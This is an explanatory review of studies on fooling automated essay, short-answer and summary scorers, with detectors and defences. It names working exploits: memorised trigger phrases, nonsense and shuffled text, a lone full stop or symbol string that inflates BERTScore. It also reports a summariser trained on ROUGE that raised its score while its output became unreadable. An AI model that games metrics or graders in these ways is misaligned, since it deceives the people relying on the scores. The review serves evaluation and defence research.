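In *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018) tested whether a neural essay scorer had learned to recognize coherence. They chose 2,081 high-scoring essays from the 2012 ASAP contest (on the first task, for example, those with at least 10 out of 12) and assumed that these were coherent. They then shuffled each essay's sentences in ten different ways, which gave 20,810 incoherent essays made of good sentences.

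On ordinary essays, their copy of Taghipour and Ng's scorer reached a QWK of 0.739. But it scored an original essay above its own shuffled version only 43% of the time. When each original was compared with all the shuffled essays in the test, including those made from other essays, the original scored higher 47% of the time. Both figures are below the 50% expected by chance. They don't measure how far apart the scores were.

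ASAP includes short-answer tasks where order hardly matters, such as the one on docking airships, so some shuffled answers may be nearly as good as the originals. The researchers don't discuss this weakness in the test. It cannot explain the overall result, though, because a separate model easily distinguished most originals from their shuffled versions.

That coherence model uses an LSTM to turn each sentence into a vector. For every run of three neighbouring sentences, it then estimates the probability that the run comes from an unshuffled essay. An essay of 18 sentences has 16 such runs, and its coherence score is the average of their estimates. An earlier model by other researchers multiplied the estimates, so a single one near 0 could bring the whole essay's score close to 0.

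The coherence model ranked the original above its own shuffled version, which differed only in sentence order, 94.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 68.9% when the shuffled essay could come from a different original. Different essays also vary in many other ways that can affect the model's estimate.

### Joining the two models

A scoring engine needs to both score essays and judge their coherence. Farag and colleagues first joined the vectors from the two trained models and fitted a new scoring program to the combined vectors, which helped only a little. They then trained the two models together as one network with shared word vectors and two outputs, an essay score and a coherence score.

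For ordinary essays, the target for both outputs was the rater's score. For shuffled essays, the coherence target was 0, but the essay target was still the score of the original. This trained the essay output to keep giving shuffled essays high scores, so that the system could use the gap between the two outputs as a warning.

If a shuffled essay gets 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for coherence, the gap is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system flags the essay and changes its score to 0. An ordinary essay that gets 0.8 for quality and 0.75 for coherence has a gap of 0.05, so it keeps its score of 0.8.

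| Model | QWK on ordinary essays | Original ranked above its own shuffled version | Original ranked above any shuffled essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural scorer | 0.739 | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| Entity grid | – | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Coherence model | – | 94.6% | 68.9% |
| Joined vectors | 0.719 | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| Trained together | 0.724 | 77.0% | 77.7% |

Training the models together barely reduced accuracy on ordinary essays, and the system wrongly flagged only about four in a thousand of them. The more obvious approach, giving shuffled essays a target essay score of 0 as well, failed badly because the network predicted too many zeros, and QWK on ordinary essays fell to 0.449.

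Even so, 77% is well below the 94.6% that the coherence model achieved alone. The threshold probably explains much of the loss. Farag and colleagues set it at the average gap for shuffled essays, so many shuffled essays must have had a smaller gap and kept their high scores. If the system flagged half of them and ranked the rest at random, the original would score higher 75% of the time, close to the actual 77%. A lower threshold would catch more shuffled essays but would also give more honest students a zero.

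### A second test with shuffled essays

The system in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (Liu, Xu and Zhu, 2019) uses three separate LSTMs to score an essay's general quality, coherence and relevance to the writing task. A second program combines these scores with hand-picked features such as essay length and the number of grammatical errors.

They also used ASAP, but added a shuffled copy of every essay, not just the good ones, and set the correct score for each copy at 0. In a second test they added essays that answered a different task, also with a correct score of 0. In a third they mixed the shuffled copies with the essays from other tasks.

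| Essays added to the test | QWK, quality score alone | QWK, hand-picked features alone | QWK, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.651 |
| Wrong task | 0.169 | 0.178 | 0.883 |
| Both | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0.709 |

Without the added essays, the figures in the first two columns were 0.730 and 0.718. The hand-picked features were bound to do much worse with those essays included, because shuffling changes neither an essay's length nor its vocabulary. The full system had an advantage because it was trained on shuffled essays with a target of 0.

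Shuffled essays were also harder to learn to detect than essays on the wrong task. The relevance network needed 3 passes through its training essays, while the coherence network needed 120. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of ways to shuffle each essay. Another likely reason is that an essay on the wrong task can be detected by its vocabulary, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

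Treating 0 as the right score makes the task simpler than real grading, since many rubrics would still give a shuffled essay some credit for grammar and vocabulary. Both studies also trained their systems on essays damaged in the same way as the ones they later tested. Random shuffling is much cruder than the mistakes students are more likely to make, such as wandering off the point for a paragraph or putting a conclusion before its reasons. Neither study shows that its coherence score would detect these mistakes.

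### Shuffled essays and language models

Large language models may need no special training to notice shuffled sentences. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, shuffled sentences within paragraphs and across whole essays by English learners. Scorers based on BERT and similar models reacted to errors and to simpler or more complex language but struggled with coherence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 responded to damaged organisation but agreed less well with raters on ordinary essays. Fine-tuning a large language model on scored essays, or showing it a few examples, could produce both high agreement and sensitivity to organisation.

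Those models are now old, and there appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of how current models score shuffled essays. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tried other alterations on a scorer built with GPT-5 models but did not shuffle sentences.

The closest recent evidence comes from other tasks. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), the average rating from Gemma 3, an open model from Google, fell from 83 to 33 when the organisers shuffled the words of an answer or swapped in unrelated material. But shuffled words are much easier to notice than shuffled sentences. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) shuffled sentences, though in general texts rather than essays. The internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, changed more as shuffling increased, and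 its predictions shifted towards the word "incoherent". This is good evidence that the model detects the disorder, but the experiment does not show how many points it would take off an essay.

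## Neural scorers given altered and meaningless answers

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested scorers by applying 15 kinds of alteration to 2,600 responses from the 2012 ASAP contest. Newer designs have since replaced those scorers, but the toolkit covers far more kinds of bad writing than earlier tests did.

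### Fifteen ways to alter an essay

The researchers altered responses by:

- adding Wikipedia sentences on the task's subject, Wikipedia sentences on something else, song lyrics, parts of famous speeches, lines from the reading passage, true facts, false statements, or repeats of the student's own sentences
- deleting sentences from the beginning, from the end or at random
- introducing grammatical errors, swapping words for synonyms, or shuffling the sentences
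- replacing the whole response with a BABEL essay

Each alteration except the last affected up to 25% of the response. One altered answer, about the mood of a memoir, opens with a sentence on the economists David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus.

Kabra and colleagues tested five scorers. EASE, an open-source engine that BABEL had already fooled, uses hand-picked features. The other four are neural:

- Taghipour and Ng's LSTM
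- SkipFlow, which also compares the network's states at different points in the essay
- a memory network, which stores sample essays from each score level and compares new ones with them
- the two-stage system that Liu, Xu and Zhu designed to reject shuffled and off-topic essays, here with BERT

The researchers expected every alteration to lower the score. That is reasonable when the added text is song lyrics, though a relevant sentence from Wikipedia might improve a thin answer. EASE gave about 80% of the altered responses a higher score. When the researchers added text, the memory network raised about half the scores, by an average of 30% of the score range, and lowered most of the others.

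Taghipour and Ng's LSTM seemed to do best, lowering the scores of 91% of the responses with added text by an average of 27% of the score range. But its scores fell almost as much after deletions (26%) and modifications (23%). Farag and colleagues' copy of the same design had ranked originals above their shuffled versions less often than chance. Either the two copies behaved very differently or something besides the alterations lowered the scores, so the ranking of the five scorers deserves little weight.

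Added text raised scores partly by making responses longer. Text added at the start of a response raised the score more often when the researchers let the response grow than when they trimmed it to its original length. False statements did slightly worse than true ones, but EASE and the memory network still raised the score of about half the responses that contained them.

The BABEL essays give the clearest result, because they deserve the lowest score on any task. Kabra and colleagues print each scorer's average for each of the eight tasks. Converted to a share of the score range and averaged over the tasks, the figures are:

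| Scorer | Average score for BABEL essays (top score = 100%) |
|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 34% |
| Taghipour and Ng's LSTM | 45% |
| EASE | 65% |
| Memory network | 81% |
| Two-stage system with BERT | 92% |

The system designed to catch shuffled and off-topic essays did worst. Neither check helped, perhaps because BABEL essays contain the task's keywords and are not shuffled.

For comparison, 200 people scored some of the altered responses.

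| Alteration | People who lowered the score | Average cut |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | 91.8% | 32.8% |
| Grammatical errors | 91.3% | 39.5% |
| True facts | 88.6% | 29.2% |
| False statements | 79.9% | 23.9% |
| Repeated sentences | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled sentences | 68.6% | 24.2% |

(The published table also has rows for relevant Wikipedia sentences and random deletions, but their figures are identical, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

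On a ten-point scale, people took off three or four points on average, while the scorers added one point on some tests and took off no more than two on others. The comparison is a little unfair to the scorers, because people also saw the original response, which made the changes obvious, and because the researchers chose alterations that the scorers had handled badly. People also took off more for true statements than for false ones, so they may not have been checking the facts closely either.

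### Tracing a score to single words

A scorer is overstable if its score doesn't change when the text becomes much worse, and oversensitive if its score changes a lot after a small edit that should not matter. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found both faults in the same scorers and looked for the cause. They tested SkipFlow (QWK 0.76 on ordinary essays), a memory network (0.78) and their own simple BERT-based scorer (0.74).

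To find out which words a score came from, they used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty essay, which should score 0, and moves in small steps to the real one. This is possible because a neural scorer represents words as numbers, which a program can scale up gradually from zero. At each step, the method measures how strongly the score responds to a slight increase in each number:

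credit for xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x

Here F is the scorer, x is the essay and b is the empty essay. The credits add up to the essay's score.

Take an invented scorer that looks for two words, "censorship" and "shelf", and computes

score = 2c + cs

where c and s are the strengths of the two words. Both rise from 0 to 1, and the final score is 3. The score responds to "censorship" at a rate of 2 + s, which climbs from 2 to 3 and averages 2.5. It responds to "shelf" at a rate of c, which averages 0.5. So "censorship" gets a credit of 2.5 and "shelf" gets 0.5.

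On a real essay about censorship in libraries, SkipFlow gave no credit to anything after roughly the first 30% of the text. The BERT scorer gave most of its credit to the markers that show where a text begins and ends. Across the essays for that task, the memory network credited words like "to", "of" and "are" most strongly, more than "shelves" or "libraries".

Singla and colleagues then deleted the words with the least credit, which left the essays ungrammatical. The BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its original QWK with a quarter of the words removed, and the other two did so with even more removed. Deleting 40% of the words changed the memory network's scores by less than 1%, although deleting a similar number in the earlier study had lowered them by 20%.

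Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for the BERT scorer, and about half of the changes raised the score. The credit each word received hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the scorers treated an essay as a "bag of words", ignoring order and context. LSTMs and BERT can both represent word order, but these scorers had evidently not learned to use it much from training on scored essays.

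The scorers didn't check facts either. When the researchers put "the world is flat" at the start of a student's story about patience, the first of the three scores out of 30 rose from 24 to 25, the second stayed at 18, and the third rose from 21 to 22.

In BABEL essays, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" got negative credit from the neural scorers, while "celebration" and "establishment" got positive credit. This contradicts the common explanation that BABEL succeeds because scorers reward rare words. E-rater's equation did reward them, but these neural scorers must have overrated nonsense for some other reason.

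### Three words that change a score

To test for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for short phrases that would change the score of almost any essay. Their program starts with "the" repeated several times, then replaces each word with the one that should move scores furthest in the desired direction, and repeats this over many essays. The search requires access to the scorer, but any student could memorise a phrase once it has been found.

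Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised all of SkipFlow's scores on one task, by an average of half the score range. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of its scores on another task, by an average of 30% of the range. These phrases were among the most effective. In the published results for five tasks, three-word phrases raised between 41% and 100% of the scores, and they worked least often on the task with the longest essays. About 80% of the phrases also worked on tasks other than the one used to find them.

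This happens because some of the words in these phrases are rare in the training essays and occur mostly in essays with one particular score. Singla and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of actual over expected frequency, which the "a desks" example used for pairs of words. On one task, "homesickness" and the top score had a PMI of 1.78, so they occurred together at least three times as often as expected by chance. The misspelling "conclution" had a PMI of 1.33 with a score of 0. In good-faith essays, such words are fair clues to quality, as Page's counts were. But Page chose his proxies and published a list of them, while a neural scorer learns thousands that nobody has inspected.

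Two experienced raters compared 50 altered essays from each test with the originals. They wanted lower scores in every overstability test, though in only 78% of cases when words were replaced with synonyms. They recommended only a small reduction for the added phrases.

### Random letters as short answers

Short-answer scorers grade content and usually ignore writing quality. If the question is what pandas eat, a scorer should accept "Pendas are eating bambboo". Many scorers therefore use short runs of letters as features, since "bambboo" still shares "bam" and "amb" with the correct spelling.

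Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested whether automated scorers would also give credit to fake answers. They generated 25,000 of them for ten questions from a public collection of US high-school answers. Some were random letters or random words, some were lists of relevant nouns, and some were correct answers with the words shuffled. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote others that were fluent but had the wrong content.

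Fake answers counted as accepted if they got any score above 0. A scorer based on runs of letters and words accepted about 23% of them, and a neural scorer accepted about 47%. The neural scorer did better on real answers, with a QWK of 0.77 against 0.67.

Each scorer had one question on which it accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers. The string in the paper's title got full marks on a chemistry question. It contains "ns", "nv" and "kg", which occur in good answers as part of "constant", part of "investigation" and the abbreviation for kilogram.

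Less extreme changes can also fool a scorer. For *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems* (2024), Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues took answers that raters had scored 0 and put a random adjective before every noun, producing phrases like "the dark experiment". A scorer trained on about 1,700 student answers to the same chemistry question rejected only 45% of the altered answers. The paper doesn't report how many of these wrong answers the scorer would have accepted without the adjectives, so the effect of the adjectives is unclear.

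### Gaming a medical exam

The most realistic test of this kind involves ACTA, a system for marking short answers in medical exams. ACTA uses a version of BERT to turn an answer into a vector, finds the most similar answer that a person has already marked, and gives the new answer the same mark if the two are similar enough. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 71 questions from an exam for medical students in the US and Canada. Most of the researchers worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners.

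On real answers, ACTA had an F1 of 0.98 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. The researchers then simulated students who did not know the diagnosis. Some answers consisted of words copied from the description of the patient, some summarised the case, and some listed several diagnoses, including the correct one. The exam's rules treat such mixed lists as wrong.

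| Strategy | Accepted at first | Accepted after training on all three strategies | Accepted after training on only the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Several diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Listing diagnoses worked best, and it is the obvious strategy for a student with partial knowledge. In an earlier study by Baldwin and colleagues, it succeeded 57% of the time against a similar system.

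Training on fake answers marked as wrong helped a great deal, and F1 on real answers stayed at 0.98. The last column shows a harder test, because real students may use a strategy the developers have not thought of. Training on the other two strategies cut acceptance of mixed lists from 43.5% to 6.7% but did nothing against copied words. The researchers suspect that the system partly memorised the patterns of the fakes. They also warn that defences like this could penalise legitimate answers, especially those from non-native speakers.

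GPT-4 made different mistakes. On samples of 100 fake answers, it accepted 11% of the copied words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed lists, although it accepted 6% of wrong answers by real students. When it accepted random words, it had sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and credited the student with it. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a similar fault in another language model. That model rejected more than 90% of empty or manipulative answers but sometimes filled in the missing reasoning when the answer was just the word "solution".

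Newer scorers also seem harder to fool by repetition. When Walsh and Ivan duplicated answers to a test of professional judgement, the average score from their GPT-5-based system fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5. They cite an earlier neural scorer that gave duplicated answers 0.93 points more on a scale of 1 to 6. Adding one memorised, formulaic sentence still raised their system's average slightly, to 3.28.

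### Why ordinary test answers hide these faults

Agreement with raters can reveal a weakness only if enough answers in the test set trigger it. If 100 of 10,000 medical answers listed several diagnoses, ACTA would wrongly accept about 44 of them at the original rate. That is less than half a percent of all the answers, so F1 would barely change.

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues trained scorers of the same design on answers from different groups of people, then gave the scorers strings of words taken from general English text.

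| Question | Training answers | Answers scored 0 by raters | QWK on real answers | Nonsense rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 300 by students | 14% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Chemistry | 328 by online workers | More than half | 0.15 | 100% |
| Physics | 300 by students | 17% | 0.56 | 0% |
| Physics | 330 by online workers | More than a third | 0.56 | 63–71% |

The two physics scorers have the same QWK, but one accepts all the nonsense answers and the other rejects about two-thirds of them. The comparison is not exact, because each QWK is for answers from the scorer's own group. The chemistry scorer that rejects all the nonsense is poor at scoring real answers, so a scorer can't be judged on rejecting nonsense alone either.

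The scorers trained on 300 student answers also accepted nearly everything in German, French and Spanish. The researchers think these scorers had seen too few wrong answers to learn to recognize them. But more data did not solve the problem for physics, where a scorer trained on 2,186 student answers reached a QWK of 0.65 and still accepted more than 80% of the English nonsense.

### What the defences catch and what they cost

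The simplest defence is to remove the features that let nonsense through. When Ding and colleagues removed the features based on letter sequences and single words, their feature-based scorer rejected nearly all fake answers of most kinds, but it still accepted up to 40% of those made from longer word sequences. Removing the letter features also disadvantages students who know the answer but can't spell it, since those features were there to help them.

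Training on bad examples keeps those features. Ding and colleagues got the best balance by adding shuffled answers to the training set. Their scorer then rejected most fakes, with the smallest loss of agreement on real answers. Results on essays were weaker. Kabra and colleagues trained scorers on altered essays, using the original score minus the average human deduction as the target, and saw only marginal improvement. Essays may be harder because the scorer has to learn how much to deduct, while a short-answer scorer only has to learn to mark the fakes wrong.

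A separate detector can flag suspicious texts without changing the scorer. Singla and colleagues built two. The first looks for words with unusually high credit, since the words in their trigger phrases got about three times the credit of ordinary words. The second uses GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable as English, and learns the normal range from ordinary essays. Ding and colleagues tried two cruder filters on short answers. One counts strings that are not words, and the other measures perplexity with a model based only on how often each word occurs in the training answers.

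| Detector | Fakes caught | Ordinary answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual credit for words | 96–100% of trigger phrases | About 4–19%, depending on the task |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 98–100% of shuffled and BABEL essays, 80–83% of those with synonyms | About 1% |
| Share of non-words | Most answers made of random letters | 3.6% |
| Perplexity from word frequencies | More than the non-word filter | More than half |

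The false-alarm rates in the first row are calculated from the published precision and recall, given that half of the test essays contained trigger phrases. The last filter fails because its model gives any new word a probability of zero, so the filter rejects any answer that contains one.

Singla and colleagues also ran a small trial at a language-testing company, where three experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the company's scorer. The detectors caught about 92% of attempts that used nonsense, repetition or trigger words, but only 52% of those that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question. Honest writers do both, since a learner's grammar may be bad and restating the question is a normal way to begin an answer.

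The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged essay. If the system gives it a 0, an honest student loses the whole score. Sending it to a human rater protects the student but adds to the testing organisation's work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 essays contain a trigger phrase. At the worst rates in the table, the first detector would flag 99 of them along with about 18,800 honest essays, so raters would read about 190 essays for every real case. ETS's detector for BABEL essays raised far fewer false alarms, but it looks for one very distinctive kind of text.

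Referral also helps only with flagged essays. "The world is flat" is a fluent, grammatical sentence of common words, so it would probably pass all four detectors, and a rater would never see the essay.

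## Summary scoring: the same task and the same weakness

Developers of summarisers, programs that write summaries, need to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that judging content and a few linguistic qualities on the scale of the 2003 Document Understanding Conference, a large comparison of summarisers, would take over 3,000 hours of human work. Most developers therefore use programs to score summaries. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) compare this task with automated essay scoring, which also tries to measure qualities such as grammaticality, cohesion and relevance. They cite a survey in which more than 90% of studies of neural text generation relied mainly on automatic scores, and about half relied on nothing else.

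When people do judge summaries, the questions they answer resemble an essay rubric. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, asked people which of two summaries of the same news article was more readable and which was more relevant. Readability covered fluency, grammaticality and coherence. A relevant summary had to contain the article's important information without repeating itself, contradicting the article or adding unrelated material. Avoiding contradictions and additions is usually called faithfulness to the source.

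### Counting shared words

ROUGE compares a machine's summary with a reference summary, which a person wrote, by counting the words and phrases they share. An n-gram is a run of n words, so "the gunman" is a 2-gram. With one reference, Lin's basic formula is

ROUGE-N = n-grams in the reference that also occur in the machine's summary / all n-grams in the reference

A variant called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference.

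Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman". The first three candidates below are Lin's and the last is invented.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| gunman the killed police | 4/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

"The gunman kill police" turns the police into the victims, but only ROUGE-L scores it below "police kill the gunman". ROUGE-1 gives full marks to the reference written backwards. The invented candidate is good English and means the same as the reference, but shares only the word "the" with it. Extra references help with this, because Lin scores a summary against each one and takes the best result.

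Lin's formula measures recall, the share of the reference that the summary reproduces, so a summariser could do well by copying out the whole article. Much research uses CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with short highlights that serve as reference summaries. In the version that Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used, articles averaged 632 words and references 53. Mu and Lim found that about three-quarters of a reference's words also occur in its article. A copy of the article would therefore match about 40 of the 53 words, for a recall of 75%. Researchers now usually report F1 instead, which for ROUGE-1 is

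F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

For the copied article, this is 80/685, or about 12%. F1 makes extreme padding useless, but Mu and Lim cite a 2019 study in which ROUGE still rose as summaries got longer.

Lin tested ROUGE by correlating each summariser's average ROUGE score with its average human score. But the human judges had scored how much of the reference summary's content each summary covered, not how well it read. Mu and Lim add that early summarisers mostly picked whole sentences from the source, so their output was nearly always grammatical. ROUGE could ignore grammar when scoring those programs, and e-rater could ignore nonsense when scoring good-faith essays, because those flaws were rare in the texts being scored.

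### Matching words by meaning

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed a measure for machine translation that researchers also apply to summaries. It matches synonyms and words with the same stem, such as "kill" and "killed". If P is the share of the candidate's words that match and R is the share of the reference's words that match, then

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

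The first part of the score depends mostly on recall. The second is a penalty for word order, which grows as the matching words split into more chunks. A chunk is a run of matching words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. All four words of "police kill the gunman" match in a single chunk, for a score of 0.99. "The gunman kill police" has three chunks and scores 0.79. The reference written backwards has four chunks and still scores 0.50, because the penalty can't cut the score by more than half.

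BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BERTScore*, replaces word matching with vectors from BERT or a similar neural model. These vectors depend on the surrounding words as well as the word itself. Zhang and colleagues wanted to fix cases like the reference "people like foreign cars", where METEOR prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

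- recall = the average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token in the candidate
- precision = the same average over the candidate's tokens
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions, not summaries. For Czech-to-English translation, its F1 had a correlation of 0.99 with human judgments of the competing systems, compared with 0.97 for BLEU, an older measure based on word overlap. For Turkish to English, with only five systems to compare, the correlation was 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.66 for BLEU. Mu and Lim cite later research in which BERTScore matched human judgments of summaries no better than ROUGE did.

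### Training a summariser on ROUGE

Students usually have to guess what will raise their score, but developers can train a summariser directly to maximise ROUGE. Paulus and colleagues did this with a neural summariser they had first trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word of each reference summary.

They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it earns a higher reward. For each training article, the summariser writes two summaries, one by always taking the most probable next word and one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. The reward is based only on the summary's ROUGE-L score. If the random summary scores 0.45 and the other 0.40, training makes the random summary's words more probable. If the random summary scores 0.35 instead, training makes its words less probable.

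Another version combined this reward with ordinary next-word prediction. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

(Researchers usually multiply these measures by 100.)

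Training with ROUGE as the reward raised ROUGE scores but cut readability by more than a third. Relevance also fell, which is more surprising because ROUGE is supposed to measure content.

One test article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had failed to start a race in Bahrain. The summariser with the ROUGE reward scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the ordinary one scored 41.58. The higher-scoring summary starts well but breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races". The combined version wrote proper sentences, but one nonsensically describes Button as somebody's team-mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain". The relevance question covered only how well a summary captured the important parts of the article, so the answers may not reflect errors like this.

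Next-word prediction helped because it rewards normal English, which ROUGE doesn't. The choice of reward also mattered. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The paper's abstract reports that the model scored 41.16 on ROUGE-1 and that people found its summaries better. But the version that scored 41.16 produced the least readable summaries, and people gave the good ratings to the combined version.

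Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, kept the combined training to protect readability and added rewards for including important information and for entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from another. They also had people compare their summariser's output with an earlier system's, and it did better on both relevance and readability. Mu and Lim are therefore unfair to complain that ROUGE was in the end the only justification for the summariser.

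### High scores for text that is not a summary

Mu and Lim tried to get high scores with text that was obviously not a good summary. To raise ROUGE scores, they trained a neural model to predict which words of an article would appear in its reference summary. A simple program then found the longest run of those words in the article, copied it out, crossed off the words it had used and repeated this until only runs of fewer than three words were left.

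A single full stop was enough to score well on BERTScore. Mu and Lim also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates so far, to find a long string of symbols that scores well against almost any sentence.

The example article is about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen's hopes of playing for England again. The good summary comes from SimCLS, a leading summariser of 2021.

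| Text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 55.45 | 18.18 | 40.03 | 85.56 |
| Broken sentences | 56.84 | 21.51 | 47.26 | 85.95 |
| A single full stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88.47 |
| Symbols, then broken sentences | 56.84 | 21.51 | 47.26 | 87.00 |

The broken text opens with a nearly normal sentence about Pietersen running out of time and ends with "three in the. the Ashes and he s."

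Putting the symbols first lets one text get an undeservedly high score on every measure. BERT can take only 512 tokens, and the string of symbols is longer than that, so the broken sentences that follow never affect BERTScore. The symbols don't affect ROUGE, which counts only letters and numbers.

The combined text averaged 46.71 on ROUGE-1 across the 11,490 test articles, just above SimCLS at 46.67. A version that also copied runs of two words reached 48.18. Both versions scored below SimCLS on ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. When Mu and Lim averaged the rankings on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, their nonsense text came second, behind SimCLS and ahead of five other well-known summarisers.

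ROUGE fails here because it has no measure of grammar beyond short runs of shared words. Its score for the broken text is still partly right, since the neural model had to learn which parts of an article matter. A reader of the fragments would learn that Pietersen had scored 170 for Surrey and that time was running out for him. But ROUGE measures content, and it is a mistake to treat its score as a judgment of the whole summary.

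METEOR's penalty for word order should have helped, but it is small even when the matching words come in short runs. If every run has three words, the penalty is 0.5 × (1/3)³, or less than 2% of the score.

BERTScore can be gamed for a different reason. Its vectors tend to have high cosines even when the words are unrelated, and a single token can match every token in the reference. Suppose the reference is "Police killed the gunman." and the candidate is just a full stop. In this invented example, its cosines are 0.82, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.84 with the four words and 0.95 with the reference's full stop. Precision is 0.95, because the candidate's only token best matches the reference's full stop. Recall is the average of all five cosines, 0.85. F1 is therefore 0.90.

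Mu and Lim used the default setting of the BERTScore package from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score* gives the defaults: for English, the package uses a model called RoBERTa-large and doesn't rescale the scores. Rescaling is an option that Zhang and colleagues added because raw scores fall in a narrow range:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

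Here b is the average score for a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences. If b were 0.83, for example, the good summary's score would fall from 85.56 to about 15, and the full stop's from 88.47 to about 32. Both scores would look poor, so a developer might suspect that something was wrong. But the full stop would still score higher, because rescaling never changes the order.

The example makes the full stop look better than it usually is. Its average over many sentences was about 89.2, only slightly above the 88.85 for SimCLS. Mu and Lim label their figures "BERTScore" without specifying precision or F1. If they are precision scores, the result is easier to explain, because most summaries contain a full stop for the candidate to match.

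Mu and Lim accept that such texts are easy to detect. A filter could look for long strings of symbols, and a grammar checker could catch the broken sentences. On 100 articles, a grammar-correction tool rated their nonsense texts worse than the output of all six real summarisers they tested. But another check, which compares the grammatical relations in a summary with those in the reference summary, rated the nonsense above two of the six.

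A developer can also ask a large language model to judge summaries. Given the article, the summary and a list of qualities to rate, the model can check the summary's claims against the article without a reference summary. It would probably reject a summary consisting only of a full stop or a page of symbols, since Gemma 3 rated damaged answers much lower in the ELOQUENT test.

A fluent summary with a wrong fact is a harder test for a scorer, and Mu and Lim expected attackers to turn to such summaries once text had to be grammatical to score well. Against "police killed the gunman", "police freed the gunman" gets 3/4 on ROUGE-1, the same as "police kill the gunman".

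### Scoring students' summaries

Teachers also assign summaries, because writing one makes students separate main ideas from details. Summary Street, a classroom program from the University of Colorado, checks summaries with latent semantic analysis, the method behind the Intelligent Essay Assessor. Miller reviews the two programs together. In *Developing Summarization Skills through the Use of LSA-Based Feedback*, Kintsch, Steinhart and colleagues (2000) describe how they developed Summary Street with two sixth-grade teachers.

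The developers first compared each student's summary with four or five written by teachers and researchers, and used the best match because even these experts disagreed about what to include. Writing new reference summaries for every text took too much work, so the developers switched to comparing students' summaries with the source text.

The teacher divides the source into sections, and the program computes the cosine between the student's summary and each section. If a cosine is below a threshold, the program flags that section as poorly covered and links to it. It also checks sentences for irrelevance, suggested by a cosine below about 0.30 with the whole source, and for repetition, suggested by a cosine above about 0.80 between two sentences. Length limits discourage students from copying most of the source.

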